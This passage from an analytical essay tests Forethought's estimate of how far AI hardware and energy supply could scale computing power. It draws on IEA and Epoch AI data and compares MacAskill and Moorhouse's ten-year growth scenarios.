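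AI's share of the world's electricity use has changed much more. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would draw about 30 gigawatts, including cooling and other equipment. Running nonstop for a year, they would use about 260 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency says in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that all data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, and elsewhere that this was 1.5% of world electricity demand. So AI's share could have been as high as 0.8%.

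The agency's forecasts imply a similar maximum. It expects AI-focused data centres to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, while consumption by all data centres rises from 485 to 950 terawatt-hours. Unless consumption by other data centres falls, the AI-focused ones can't have used more than about 230 terawatt-hours in 2025, or 0.7% of world demand.

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before, according to Enlit World. Another 50% increase in 2026 would bring AI's share to about 1.2%. That share could then grow only 8- to 25-fold before reaching 10% to 30%, whereas Forethought assumed a hundredfold increase. The next table combines the updated figures.

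| How far hardware gets | Chips | AI's share of electricity | Energy supply | Total OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present kind of chip, 100 times the energy | 2.2–2.5 | 0.9–1.4 | 2 | 5–6 |
| Landauer's limit, 3,000 times the energy | 6.6 | 0.9–1.4 | 3.5 | 11–11.5 |
| Landauer's limit, all the sun's energy | 6.6 | 0.9–1.4 | 12.5 | 20–20.5 |

Forethought's published 11 OOMs survive the update, but only because rounding had left almost one OOM to spare. About half of the 11 depends on a new kind of computing and on solar power at a planetary scale. Without them, hardware could add five or six. (Electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use, so an economy that ran entirely on solar electricity could win back up to 0.7.)

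### When chips are scarcer than energy

Measuring in joules makes sense for a physical limit, but AI companies now spend far more on chips than on electricity. Ho and colleagues give the example of an H100 that cost $30,000 in 2023. Running it at full power for five years would use about $3,000 worth of electricity. A chip with the same price and speed that needed no electricity would reduce the total cost by only 9%.

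Chips that are more efficient but no faster add computing power only if factories can make enough of them. A 100-megawatt site can run 40,000 Rubin chips. If each chip used 1/200 as much power at the same speed, the site could run 8 million, but its owner would have to buy another 7.96 million. If each chip instead became 200 times as fast on the same power, the site would gain as much computing power with only 40,000 chips. Forethought counts these two improvements equally in its calculation.

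As chips get cheaper, energy makes up a larger share of the cost of computing. At the efficiency limit for CMOS, the work that an H100 does in five years would use about $15 of electricity at 2023 prices. Even if chips were free, that work could become at most about 2,200 times cheaper than the original $33,000. So if energy prices stay flat, computing power per dollar can improve by roughly 3.4 OOMs with CMOS chips. Any further growth in computing power would require more spending or cheaper energy.

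For now, the supply of chips and the money to buy them are likely to limit computing power well before physics does. The hardware loops could add the full 11 OOMs if factories kept up, but that figure is no reason to think they would.

### What a decade could bring

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimates for ten years of growth are much smaller, with hardware adding about four OOMs. They think the largest training runs can grow about 10,000-fold before power and other constraints stop that growth, probably well within a decade. They also assume that computing power for running AI grows 2.5-fold a year, or about 10,000-fold over ten years.

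They give two scenarios for the decade after AI matches human researchers.

| Growth over ten years | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | none | 1,000 times |
| Computing power for running AI | 1,000 times | 10,000 times |
| Software efficiency | 10,000 times | 10 million times |
| AI research effort | 10⁷ times | 10¹⁴ times |

Research effort is the product of the other three rows, so growth in hardware counts twice, once for training and once for running AI. Hardware therefore adds seven orders of magnitude in the aggressive scenario, though the stock of chips grows by only about four.

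Neither scenario needs hardware feedback. In both, computing power grows at most 2.5-fold a year, slower than the 3.3-fold a year Epoch AI has measured since 2022. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots and automated factories to produce many more chips eventually, but their case for a sudden speed-up in technology doesn't depend on this.

Even four OOMs in ten years would strain the electricity supply. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the energy efficiency of graphics chips has doubled about every 2.7 years. At that rate, chips become about 13 times as efficient in a decade, and a 10,000-fold increase in computing power takes about 770 times as much electricity. Starting from 30 gigawatts, AI would need six times as much electricity as the world uses today. If chips reached the CMOS limit within the decade, AI would need about 40% of today's world supply.

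The International Energy Agency expects far less than this by 2030. If AI-focused data centres triple their electricity use between 2025 and 2030 and efficiency keeps improving on trend, computing power will rise about elevenfold, or one order of magnitude. The growth that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume would give two orders of magnitude over the same period, and the recent 3.3-fold annual growth would give 2.6. However, the agency says data centres face near-term bottlenecks and have more room to grow later.

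### What an order of magnitude buys

Forethought counts each thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump in ability like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, so six orders of magnitude (OOMs) from chip technology would produce two jumps. Chip production would add about two more using energy on Earth (five OOMs, or 1.7 jumps before rounding), or about five more using all the sun's energy (14 OOMs).

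Other estimates of the number of OOMs per jump are fairly close. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the two jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-4 at five to six OOMs, or about seven if they include improvements made after the main training run. Situational Awareness' *From AGI to Superintelligence* puts them at five or more. At 2.5 to 3.5 OOMs per jump, 11 OOMs would amount to between 3 and 4.5 jumps. Two jumps separate GPT-2, which wrote grammatical sentences that meant very little, from GPT-4, which could answer difficult questions about law and science.

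The conversion assumes, without evidence, that each further thousandfold increase raises ability as much as the last, even far above human level. It also treats an OOM from chips as equal to one from software, which is a bigger problem if software has stalled. Raw computing power grew by about four OOMs between GPT-2 and GPT-4, and better algorithms supplied the rest of the gain. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the two work together, so one can't simply project the effect of either alone over many OOMs.

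MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research which found that developers make the best use of computing power for training when they enlarge the model and its data about equally. To use 11 more orders of magnitude of computing power this way, a developer would need a model about 300,000 times as large, trained on about 300,000 times as much data. More chips could generate only some of that data.

A jump in ability also requires a company to concentrate its chips on training. If chip production grows a thousandfold but the new chips are spread among a thousand companies, the largest training run may not grow at all. Distance also limits training runs, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. A signal takes more than 16 minutes to cross Earth's orbit, so chips powered by solar farms around the sun would probably be better at running many separate AIs than at training one enormous model.

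MacAskill and Moorhouse use a chess game to illustrate that greater ability can be worth much more than extra copies. In 1999, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against tens of thousands of people, who voted on each of their moves after four strong players had made suggestions.

Copies could still achieve a great deal. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, total research effort has to grow about 600-fold in ten years to fit a century of technological progress into that decade. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow cautiously for slow experiments and scarce equipment. By that estimate, once AI matched human researchers, four OOMs more computing power for running it would be enough, even with no further software progress. That is well under half of Forethought's 11 OOMs, but it has to arrive within ten years.
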